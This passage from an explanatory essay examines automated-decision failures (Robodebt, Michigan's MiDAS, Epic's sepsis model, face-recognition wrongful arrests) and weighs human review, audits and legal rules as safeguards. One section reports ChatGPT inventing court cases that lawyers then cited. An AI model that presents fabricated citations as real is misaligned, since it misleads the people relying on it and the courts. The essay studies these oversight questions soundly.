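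In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. According to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, this brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion. Most of that is cancelled or refunded debt, and about A$587 million is compensation. Few officials have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which reported in March 2026 that two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. That body cleared the other four of corruption, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It didn't refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, partly because the key admissions they had made to investigators couldn't be used in a criminal court.

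### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in late 2013. The software decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to run without human oversight, which makes sense only if its fraud findings are nearly always right.

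Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but records can show only that a claimant's figures differ from her employer's, not why. People who later sued said that MiDAS made much the same mistake as Robodebt by spreading a claimant's earnings evenly over three months, so an honest report of a week without pay could look like a lie. MiDAS then sent the claimant an online questionnaire, and if she didn't answer in time, it could find her guilty of fraud by default.

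MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed only some of these cases and found 93% of the accusations in them wrong, more than 20,000 in all. In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency carried out a separate review of about 28,000 cases, and by May it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reached that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the same rate held for all 28,000, the agency would have withdrawn about another 13,300 accusations. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims.

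Even the lower error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud. In the earlier example, where a wrong accusation did four times as much harm as a right one did good, an agency had to be 80% sure before it accused anyone. MiDAS's accusations were right 7% of the time in the first review and about half the time in the second. The agency could have found this out with little work. If 93% of the early accusations were false, a clerk who checked 50 of them by hand could have expected to find 46 or 47 false ones.

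Instead, the errors came out through complaints. FOX 17, a local television station, spent a year reporting on innocent people whom the state had fined tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, the agency said its employees would start double-checking the software's findings. The following April, the state's Auditor General found that the agency still needed to explain its accusations better to the people it accused.

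By August 2017 the agency had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. It has also awarded the consultancy Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. A refund doesn't undo all the harm, since a family that went two years without the money may have lost its home or car.

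### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Epic had developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

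Epic said its sepsis model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't between 76% and 83% of the time, which is the same accuracy measure used for HireVue's hiring software. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that it did so 63% of the time (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The first row and column of the table are calculated from the totals in their paper.

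| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It flagged 18% of patients and caught 33% of cases, which is better than the 18% it would have caught by flagging patients at random. But doctors had already given timely antibiotics in most of the cases it caught. It found 183 patients with sepsis whom they hadn't treated promptly, or about one for every 38 alerts.

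The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to determine who had sepsis, and hospitals don't all bill in the same way. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a doctor acted on it, such as by ordering antibiotics, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. An alarm that goes off when a doctor has already begun treatment will look accurate in old records without giving the doctor any new information.

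The Michigan result didn't settle how well the model worked either, because performance at one hospital didn't guarantee similar performance at another. Outside tests of the first version have produced results from 47%, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

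Epic released a second version in 2022 that fixed some of these problems and let hospitals adjust the model to their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems. For each health system, they picked the alert level that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

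| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Accuracy measure | Score needed for an alert | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere. On the same patients, the old version scored 65% to 84%, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were right. Most of the new version's alerts are still false. MetroHealth had the best accuracy but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The alert thresholds that caught 60% of cases also differed so much that a hospital couldn't safely copy another's setting. If Michigan had waited for a score of 37, as Emory did, it would have missed more of its sepsis patients.

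These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. The developer advised ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. All four systems had also tuned the model to their own records first, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that hasn't. The researchers didn't examine whether the alerts save lives.

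These tables do not show how many people were harmed, because doctors may have caught cases that the model missed. There has been no inquiry or compensation fund like Australia's. The remedy so far is a better model, but hospitals have to choose to use it. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still had the original model.

### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

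Police use face recognition to search a database for people who look like a suspect. The software converts each face into numbers, compares them, and returns a list of candidates. The companies that sell it claim less for it than Epic claimed for its alarm. They generally warn police to treat a match as a lead and to look for other evidence, but several detectives have treated a match as an identification.

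In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, an officer photographed the security footage off a screen with his phone, and an investigator ran the blurry, shadowed picture through face recognition. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that the software rated Dillon a 93% match. He lived about 300 miles away. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports that a restaurant employee picked his photograph from a police lineup, and that this was enough for an arrest warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that Dillon had been at work on the day of the incident.

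A 93% match measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability of guilt. It doesn't account for how many other people look just as similar. Suppose a database holds 10 million innocent people, and one in a million of them resembles the suspect this closely. A search will then find about ten lookalikes. If the suspect is also in the database, a person chosen at random from the list has a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being him, and if he isn't, everyone on the list is innocent.

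The lineup adds little separate evidence, because the software had already picked out a man who looked like the culprit, and a witness could easily see the same resemblance. Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time and one of these lookalikes 60% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt only from 9% to about 12%. If police had instead found the man through a payment record, for example, he would have no special resemblance to the culprit, and a witness might pick him by mistake only 10% of the time. Being picked would then raise his chance of guilt from 9% to about 44%.

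Better evidence was available. The culprit was collecting food that somebody had ordered in advance, so there may have been an account with a name and card number, but the lawsuit says police never asked McDonald's for the order. The manager said the culprit was a regular customer. Police searched licence-plate readers for Dillon's cars and went ahead even though they found no trace of them in the area.

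Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used fake identity cards to steal from banks. A search of one card's photograph on Clearview AI, a face recognition service, led them to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, which draws on Fox News, reports that she was in custody from July 2025 until prosecutors dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve. She lost her home and her car. She alleges in her lawsuit that she has a neck tattoo, that the woman on camera had none, and that her bank and travel records would have shown she was in Tennessee.

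Police in neighbouring West Fargo had identical software and the same match as the force that asked a court to arrest her, but they declined to seek charges because nothing else supported the match. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* adds that West Fargo's rules prohibited officers from relying on face recognition alone.

In June 2026, CBS News counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, 2026). By September the count was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project. The true number is probably higher. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they used AI, so the accused may never find out why they became suspects.

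Compensation now depends on the courts. Dillon sued in June 2026 and Lipps in September. In November a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a similar case by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud although he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge said the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio still has to prove his case, but the judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects American officials from paying damages.

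### Faulty models, faulty rules and missing checks

Better AI would have fixed only some of these systems, although any of them can look like a case of bad AI. A faulty model measures or predicts badly. A faulty rule gives the wrong answer even when the computer follows it perfectly. A check is missing when somebody could have caught the mistake but had no duty, time or wish to do so.

| System | Model | Rule | Missing check |
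|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None needed | Treated average income as actual income | Staff no longer confirmed a debt before the department claimed it |
| MiDAS | Little evidence either way | Treated discrepancies as fraud | Nobody reviewed the automated accusations at first |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Poor at several hospitals | Alert level didn't suit every hospital | Many hospitals don't test such models on their own patients |
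| Face recognition | May have found real lookalikes | Police rules often required other evidence | Detectives didn't look for it, or ignored it |

A more advanced computer would still have sent the woman in the Robodebt example a bill for A$5,200, because the department had built a false assumption into its calculation. A better model did help with sepsis. It would also help with face recognition, but only to a limited extent, because a search for someone who isn't in the database can only return the wrong people.

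All four cases lacked a check, and each needed a different one. A caseworker would have needed payslips, and a hospital would have needed a few months of its own records. The Fargo detective could have asked Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, where she had been that spring, but she wrote that no one interviewed her.

### Mistaken belief and indifference

A missing check might mean that people were sure the system worked. It might also mean that they didn't mind if it didn't. An indifferent agency needs to believe very little before it accuses someone. The threshold in the benefits example weighed the good done by a right accusation, *B*, against the harm done by a wrong one, *C*. If the agency feels only a share *k* of that harm, its own threshold is

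*p* > *kC* / (*B* + *kC*).

If *C* is four times *B*, an agency that bears only 1% of the harm needs to be about 4% sure before accusing someone, instead of 80%. In the first review, 7% of MiDAS's accusations were correct. That is above the agency's 4% threshold, so showing it the true error rate wouldn't change its decision.

The officials in such an agency rely on the software without trusting it, since they may know exactly how bad it is. This isn't overtrust in the strict sense. To tell which problem an institution has, it helps to ask whether anyone looked for errors, what they did when they found some, and whether they hid them.

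Robodebt has the clearest evidence that people knew a system was faulty. Stuart Robert, one of the ministers responsible, defended averaging despite his "strong personal view" that it led to incorrect debts, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The Royal Commission said he had cited accuracy statistics "which he knew could not be right", the Goulburn Post reports. Withnell intentionally misled officials in the other department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. These efforts to hide the system's faults suggest that the people involved did not believe in it.

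But the ministers who read the proposal in Cabinet may well have believed it, and so may the Ombudsman. They trusted a description of the scheme that someone else had made misleading. Overtrust and indifference can therefore exist in the same government, and the indifference can depend on the overtrust, because officials who knew that averaging was unlawful needed other people to think it was fine.

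Michigan is harder to judge because the agency's failure to check MiDAS's accusations could have come from either trust in the system or indifference to whether it was right. The agency did eventually review the cases and return money, which fits a mistaken belief in the system, but by then it was under pressure from an audit, a member of Congress and a television station.

Hospitals are the most likely to have simply made a mistake. They had good reason to want a model that worked, because false alarms take up nurses' time and American regulators judge hospitals partly on how they handle sepsis. They also had accuracy figures from a company they already dealt with. It is less clear why so many kept the old version. Some may have tested it and got one of the better results, or found it too much work to change.

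The detectives may have believed they had the right person. Their employers had less excuse. Many forces had rules against relying on a match alone, but such rules do little if nobody checks whether officers follow them. The police have usually suffered far less from a wrongful arrest than the person jailed, though that could start to change if the Kentucky ruling leads to damages.

Indifference can also prolong mistaken belief. Finding out how often a system is wrong takes money and effort, and an institution has little reason to spend either if the errors harm someone else. Its staff may then sincerely keep trusting a bad system for years. Michigan could have found the problem by checking 50 cases, and probably would have if each false accusation had cost the agency $10,000.

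### What cases of failure leave out

These four cases, like the 283 that Raji and co-authors collected, can't show how often automated systems fail. That would still be true if the list included other well-known failures, such as the Dutch childcare benefits affair or the British Post Office's prosecutions of branch managers over shortfalls in its faulty Horizon accounting software.

The 16 known wrongful arrests can't be turned into an error rate without the total number of arrests police made after face recognition matches. If police made 10,000, the rate would be 0.16%, which might compare well with ordinary eyewitnesses. If they made 500, it would be 3.2%. Both rates assume that 16 is the full count, which it almost certainly isn't. The sepsis studies are better in this respect because they include every eligible patient in a given period, but they cover only one company's product in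 the hospitals that agreed to test it.

Selecting cases because they failed can also distort the explanation for the failures. Inquiries can demand emails and question officials, and governments set them up when they suspect misconduct, so they are more likely to uncover lies than honest mistakes. Departments that sincerely believe in a mediocre system, and face no whistleblower or angry journalist, could easily be more common than departments that lie.

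These four cases also do not show how much the missing checks mattered, because some other agencies must run software without those checks and without similar failures. To find out, someone would have to test a random sample from a list of all the systems that governments and hospitals use, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

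## Human review as a safeguard

When automated decisions lack checks, lawmakers usually respond by requiring a person to review the software's output. The rule is easy to write, and it lets the agency or company keep its software. But it reduces errors only if reviewers correct more than they introduce, and there is little evidence that they generally do.

### Europe's rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice reads this as a ban in principle, so it protects even people who don't know about it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and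 the CJEU decision on SHUFA* notes, based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) on SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only assisted its customers, such as banks. But Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges as saying that when a score was too low, the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases". They held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Otherwise, SCHUFA could have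 said that the bank made the decision, the bank could have said that its employee did, and Article 22 would not have protected the applicant from either company.

In *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French privacy regulator's research lab, Barot (2024) takes the ruling to mean that human involvement doesn't count if employees always follow the score. It is less clear whether it counts if they follow the score 70% of the time.

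People also need to understand a decision before they can contest it. In a 2025 case about the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that an organisation must explain which of a person's data it used and how, in terms the person can follow. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) adds that an organisation that considers its algorithm a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under this rule, the Idaho officials who refused to explain their benefits formula couldn't have withheld it from a regulator or court by calling it a trade secret. Breaking Article 22 may also be expensive. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) links it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

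Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer, though it doesn't apply yet. Developers of high-risk systems will have to design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable that person to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since teaching students about automation bias only partly helped in Skitka's flight simulator study.

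For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement. Even where the requirement applies, a second reviewer protects against a real lookalike little better than a witness at a lineup does.

### California's law on firing

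On 30 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that the law also covers employers that "primarily" rely on a system's output. They must have a person corroborate the output, and can't use it if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. They must also tell the worker in writing that they relied primarily on the system and that a person confirmed the result.

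How much human review helps depends on where the reviewer looks. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies a worker as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the worker's file and sees that he was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. But the California law lets reviewers corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have confirmed that the worker was absent. Similarly, an Australian official who checked a Robodebt calculation by averaging the same tax records again would have arrived at the same false debt.

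Under an earlier, stricter version of the bill, an employer that used a system even to assist with such a decision would have needed a reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill in 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he objected to making businesses give notice about even harmless tools. The vetoed bill would also have covered hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law doesn't require anyone to review the decision when a hiring tool rejects an applicant.

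Nobody has defined "primarily relies", so employers will probably argue that they relied on a manager's judgment and only consulted the software. But once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the review and notice rules. The civil penalty is small, at $500 per violation. An employer that broke the law once for each of 1,000 workers would owe $500,000. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

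### Whether reviewers can do what the rules ask

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues in detail against depending on human review. He collected 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

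| What the documents ask for | Number, out of 41 | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A token reviewer is enough to avoid them |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People mostly overrule algorithms when they shouldn't |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's rules on government face recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful" |

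Limits on solely automated decisions change little in criminal courts or child-welfare offices, where a person usually makes the final decision. Twelve of the laws and bills let people ask for a human review after the software has decided. A review helps only those who know about the right and can afford to use it, and it may come too late.

Green presents evidence that people use discretion badly. American judges often jail defendants whom a risk assessment tool recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London thought face recognition matches were right three times as often as they were.

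Officials who ask for "meaningful" review usually want the reviewer to be free to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to consider all the relevant information. Judges are already free to disagree. Green cites experiments in which explanations, which are supposed to help with understanding, made people trust wrong advice more. In one, this happened even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, people who could see a model's workings were worse at spotting its mistakes. As for considering all the information, training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

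Green is too pessimistic in one respect. He says if an algorithm leaves out something relevant, its owner should add it or stop using the algorithm. But nobody can list every relevant fact in advance, as Meehl's broken-leg example shows. Green mentions the Allegheny County hotline staff who overruled faulty risk scores, but treats them mainly as an exception, although they had information the software lacked. In a COMPAS experiment that Barot describes, participants had only a description of each defendant and a risk score, so it isn't surprising that they did worse than the algorithm.

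### A reviewer who makes things worse

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of these errors but also overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which creates 45 new errors. The agency ends up with 60 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than without review, even though it could truthfully report that its reviewer corrected 40.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Errors left |
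|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 40% of errors and overturns 5% of right decisions | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Catches 40% and overturns 2% | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| Catches 80% and overturns 5% | 80 | 45 | 65 |

The reviewer who leaves 105 errors may still be worth employing. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are accusations of fraud, and a correct accusation does *B* of good while a wrong one does 4*B* of harm. Without review, the accusations are worth 900*B* − 400*B* = 500*B*. After she clears 40 innocent people and lets 45 guilty ones go, they are worth 855*B* − 240*B* = 615*B*. But if the decisions were 1,000 approvals of benefits, 100 of them mistaken, she would stop 40 wrong payments but also cut off 45 families who were entitled to the money. An agency could therefore let reviewers overturn decisions only in the claimant's favour.

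Green notes that, in their guidance, European and British regulators warn organisations that decisions may count as solely automated if staff agree with the software too often. This warning can backfire when the software is accurate. Suppose the software gets 980 of 1,000 decisions right, and a manager wants staff to overturn 100 of the 1,000 to show that they are thinking for themselves. Even a reviewer who found all 20 errors would have to overturn 80 right decisions to reach the target, leaving 80 errors instead of 20. The SCHUFA ruling has a similar problem, because a bank would also follow a highly accurate credit score almost every time.

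### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that rules requiring human review help institutions adopt bad systems and blame someone else when the systems fail. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers, describing it as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the agency called it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

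In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, and the chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The detective deserved criticism for a poor investigation, but the chief was responsible for giving detectives a tool that, by his own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

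The Wisconsin court that upheld Eric Loomis's sentence accepted the use of a COMPAS risk score partly because judges were free to disagree with it and the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green objects that if a risk score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

These examples show institutions using reviewers as an excuse, but they do not show how often institutions adopt a bad system because of a review rule. Detroit might have used face recognition even without such a rule. Green also says that better review would make the problem worse, because critics would find it harder to argue against the system. That worry is reasonable for systems that would be unjust even if they were accurate. But if the objection is that a system makes mistakes, a reviewer who catches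 them partly addresses it. Green would rather make agencies justify a system publicly before they use it.

### What courts can do about automation bias

Someone harmed by a careless reviewer may be able to go to court. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) examines how English judges could apply judicial review, the existing law for deciding whether an official acted lawfully, to automation bias. They had not yet done so, but several of the principles seem to fit. An official who follows a fraud score and ignores the payslips in the file may have failed to consider something relevant. If she follows every score without thinking, she may have "fettered her discretion", or given up a judgment that the law requires her to make. She may also have breached her duty to find out the facts.

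A claimant can win some of these cases without mentioning automation bias. If it's clear that nobody considered her payslips, the judge doesn't need to know whether the official trusted the software too much or was careless. It is much harder to prove that a whole office relies too heavily on software. Kazim and Tomlinson imagine a system that sorts applications by risk, in an office where every high-risk applicant gets a refusal. To show that officials depended on the system too much, the applicants would need detailed records of how often officials departed from its advice. The government may not have collected these records, and may not publish them if it has.

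Even complete records of how often officials agree with the system wouldn't show whether they review its decisions. If officials refuse 98% of high-risk applicants, and 98% of those applicants are ineligible, the officials may have checked every file or none. A judge would need to know what they did with the eligible 2%. California's law avoids part of this difficulty by making the employer prove that it reviewed the decision properly, but a signed form might be enough proof.

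### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers had a duty to check what they file in court long before they had language models, and judges can punish them if they don't. A lawyer can usually find out whether a case exists in a few minutes by looking it up in a legal database. Court filings are therefore a much easier test of human review than fraud scores, which a caseworker may have no way to check.

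In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real instead of looking it up. Newspapers around the world covered the story, but courts have since found invented citations in hundreds of other filings. A named reviewer who has a clear duty to check, and who can be punished for failing to, may still not make even a simple check.

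Punishment may still deter lawyers even though the number of cases is growing. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings one year, and 1% contain an invented case. If they use it for 100,000 the next year and the share falls to 0.3%, the number of bad filings still triples, from 100 to 300. To find out whether fines deter lawyers, someone would have to check random samples of filings from before and after the fines for invented cases, and estimate how many of those filings lawyers wrote with AI.

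Lawyers also have opponents who want to find their mistakes. A benefits claimant rarely has anyone with the time and skill to check a caseworker's decision, so false debts could go unnoticed for much longer than false citations. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed a law banning lawyers from handing core work over wholly to AI. A lawyer who edits a draft without looking up its citations might still comply, depending on how courts read "wholly".

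### Deciding before seeing the advice

If reviewers are bad at checking advice, employers could, for example, require them to form their own opinion before seeing it. Barot describes an experiment in which doctors made better diagnoses after good advice and worse ones after bad advice, whether they believed the advice came from an algorithm or a person. She suggests that they may have followed it because they hadn't yet formed a view of their own, rather than because they were deferring to the machine.

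Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after giving a preliminary answer. In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance, so staff may resist having to answer first. A reviewer who has already given an answer may also be reluctant to change her mind when the software is right. And she has to work through every case herself, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

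Barot also suggests letting a person and the software decide separately, with a third party settling disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the software. Suppose all three are right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the person and the software would both be wrong in ten and would disagree in 180. The third party would get 18 of the disagreements wrong, leaving 28 errors instead of 100. But people would have to make 1,180 decisions, 180 more than without the software. The real improvement would be smaller, because everyone tends to make the same mistake when the file is wrong.

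An organisation could save money by sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software flags 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. The reviewer who catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of right decisions would correct 24 errors and create seven, leaving 83. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases, she would leave 105. However, the other 800 people would get a decision that no human had considered. Barot says that an arrangement like this doesn't meet the requirements of the GDPR and the AI Act unless the organisation adds further layers of human involvement.

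### Showing the evidence and raising doubts

Employers could also make the evidence easier to see. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers eight factual claims each. For every claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain the system was, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict or of the system's uncertainty.

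Participants overwhelmingly considered the documents the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had an explanation, but returned to them if the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This suggests that an agency with room on the screen for either a payslip or an explanation of it should show the payslip. The payslip should also be on the same screen rather than behind a link, because in an earlier experiment in which the sources were links to outside websites, people opened any of them only 22% to 28% of the time.

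A person can find a document useful without catching an error with it, and participants could already open the documents. In an early trial of the task with no time limit, several participants read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Warren and colleagues then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question so that people would engage with the AI's verdict. An agency could face the same choice, because an employee with enough time to read all the evidence may not need the AI's advice.

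Another approach is to interrupt the reviewer. Jovchevski and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for "reflection machines", which prompt users to reconsider a decision, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt the system's advice. For example, a fraud system could ask the caseworker which document contradicts the claimant's report. Answering properly requires opening the file, but a caseworker with three hundred files to finish by Friday may start typing the same answer every time. The closest trial result is for a simpler tool, the on-screen accuracy warnings that improved doctors' scores.

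Warnings can also increase trust in a system. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an experiment in which people who had seen an aid make mistakes trusted it more if they learned why it might make them, even when the extra trust wasn't justified. It may be safer to stop the software from making recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a particular action than when it only helps with analysis. A fraud system, for example, could list the figures that don't match without scoring the claimant or labeling her a suspected cheat.

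### Testing the reviewers

An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether screeners notice. A benefits agency could plant invented files that carry a wrong automated recommendation. Each file should contain evidence that contradicts the recommendation, and no real payment should depend on the result.

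The agency would need more than a handful of these files. If it plants ten errors and the staff catch four, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. With 100 planted errors, the agency could estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. If each file takes 15 minutes to review, that would take 25 hours of staff time, which is little for an agency with thousands of cases. It should also plant about as many files with correct recommendations, since the reviewer in the earlier example did harm by overturning too many of those.

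Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. If the software gets 1% of cases wrong and the agency adds two planted errors for every hundred real files, a caseworker will see about three times as many errors as before. But she may become too suspicious and start overturning correct decisions. These tests also can't reveal mistakes that the agency doesn't recognise as mistakes. For example, a department that believed in income averaging would have marked an official wrong for cancelling a Robodebt bill.

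## Requiring proof of performance and assigning liability

A human reviewer usually starts work after an organisation has bought its software and begun using it. A government could intervene earlier by making the organisation prove that the software works before using it on anyone. It could also hold someone liable if the software fails, or require prosecutors to show that a computer's output is reliable before a jury sees it. These rules all determine who has to produce the evidence. Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to find old payslips to disprove a debt.

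### What an agency would have to show first

Green thinks reviewers can't make up for bad software, so he wants the agency to produce the evidence, starting with a written report on why an algorithm should have any part in the decision. He wants governments to ban some uses outright, and cites police face recognition as one whose critics wouldn't be satisfied by better accuracy or closer oversight. For other uses, he says whether to use an algorithm depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs, meaning how much someone has to weigh conflicting aims in an individual case.

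| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide, using the algorithm if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people decide, using the algorithm if research shows that it helps | Only people decide |

Green judges an algorithm's trustworthiness by whether rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair at its particular task, and by whether outsiders can inspect its code and training data. An algorithm can be popular with staff and still fail these criteria. The tests must be more rigorous when a mistake would do more harm.

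If people are going to use the algorithm, the agency also has to test how they use it. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, then moving to laboratory experiments with the judges or caseworkers who will do the job. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if people made better decisions with it and could oversee it as the agency expected. In 2022 he found no policy that required such a test. Once the algorithm was in use, the agency would record how staff responded to it, including whether they overruled it more often for one race than another.

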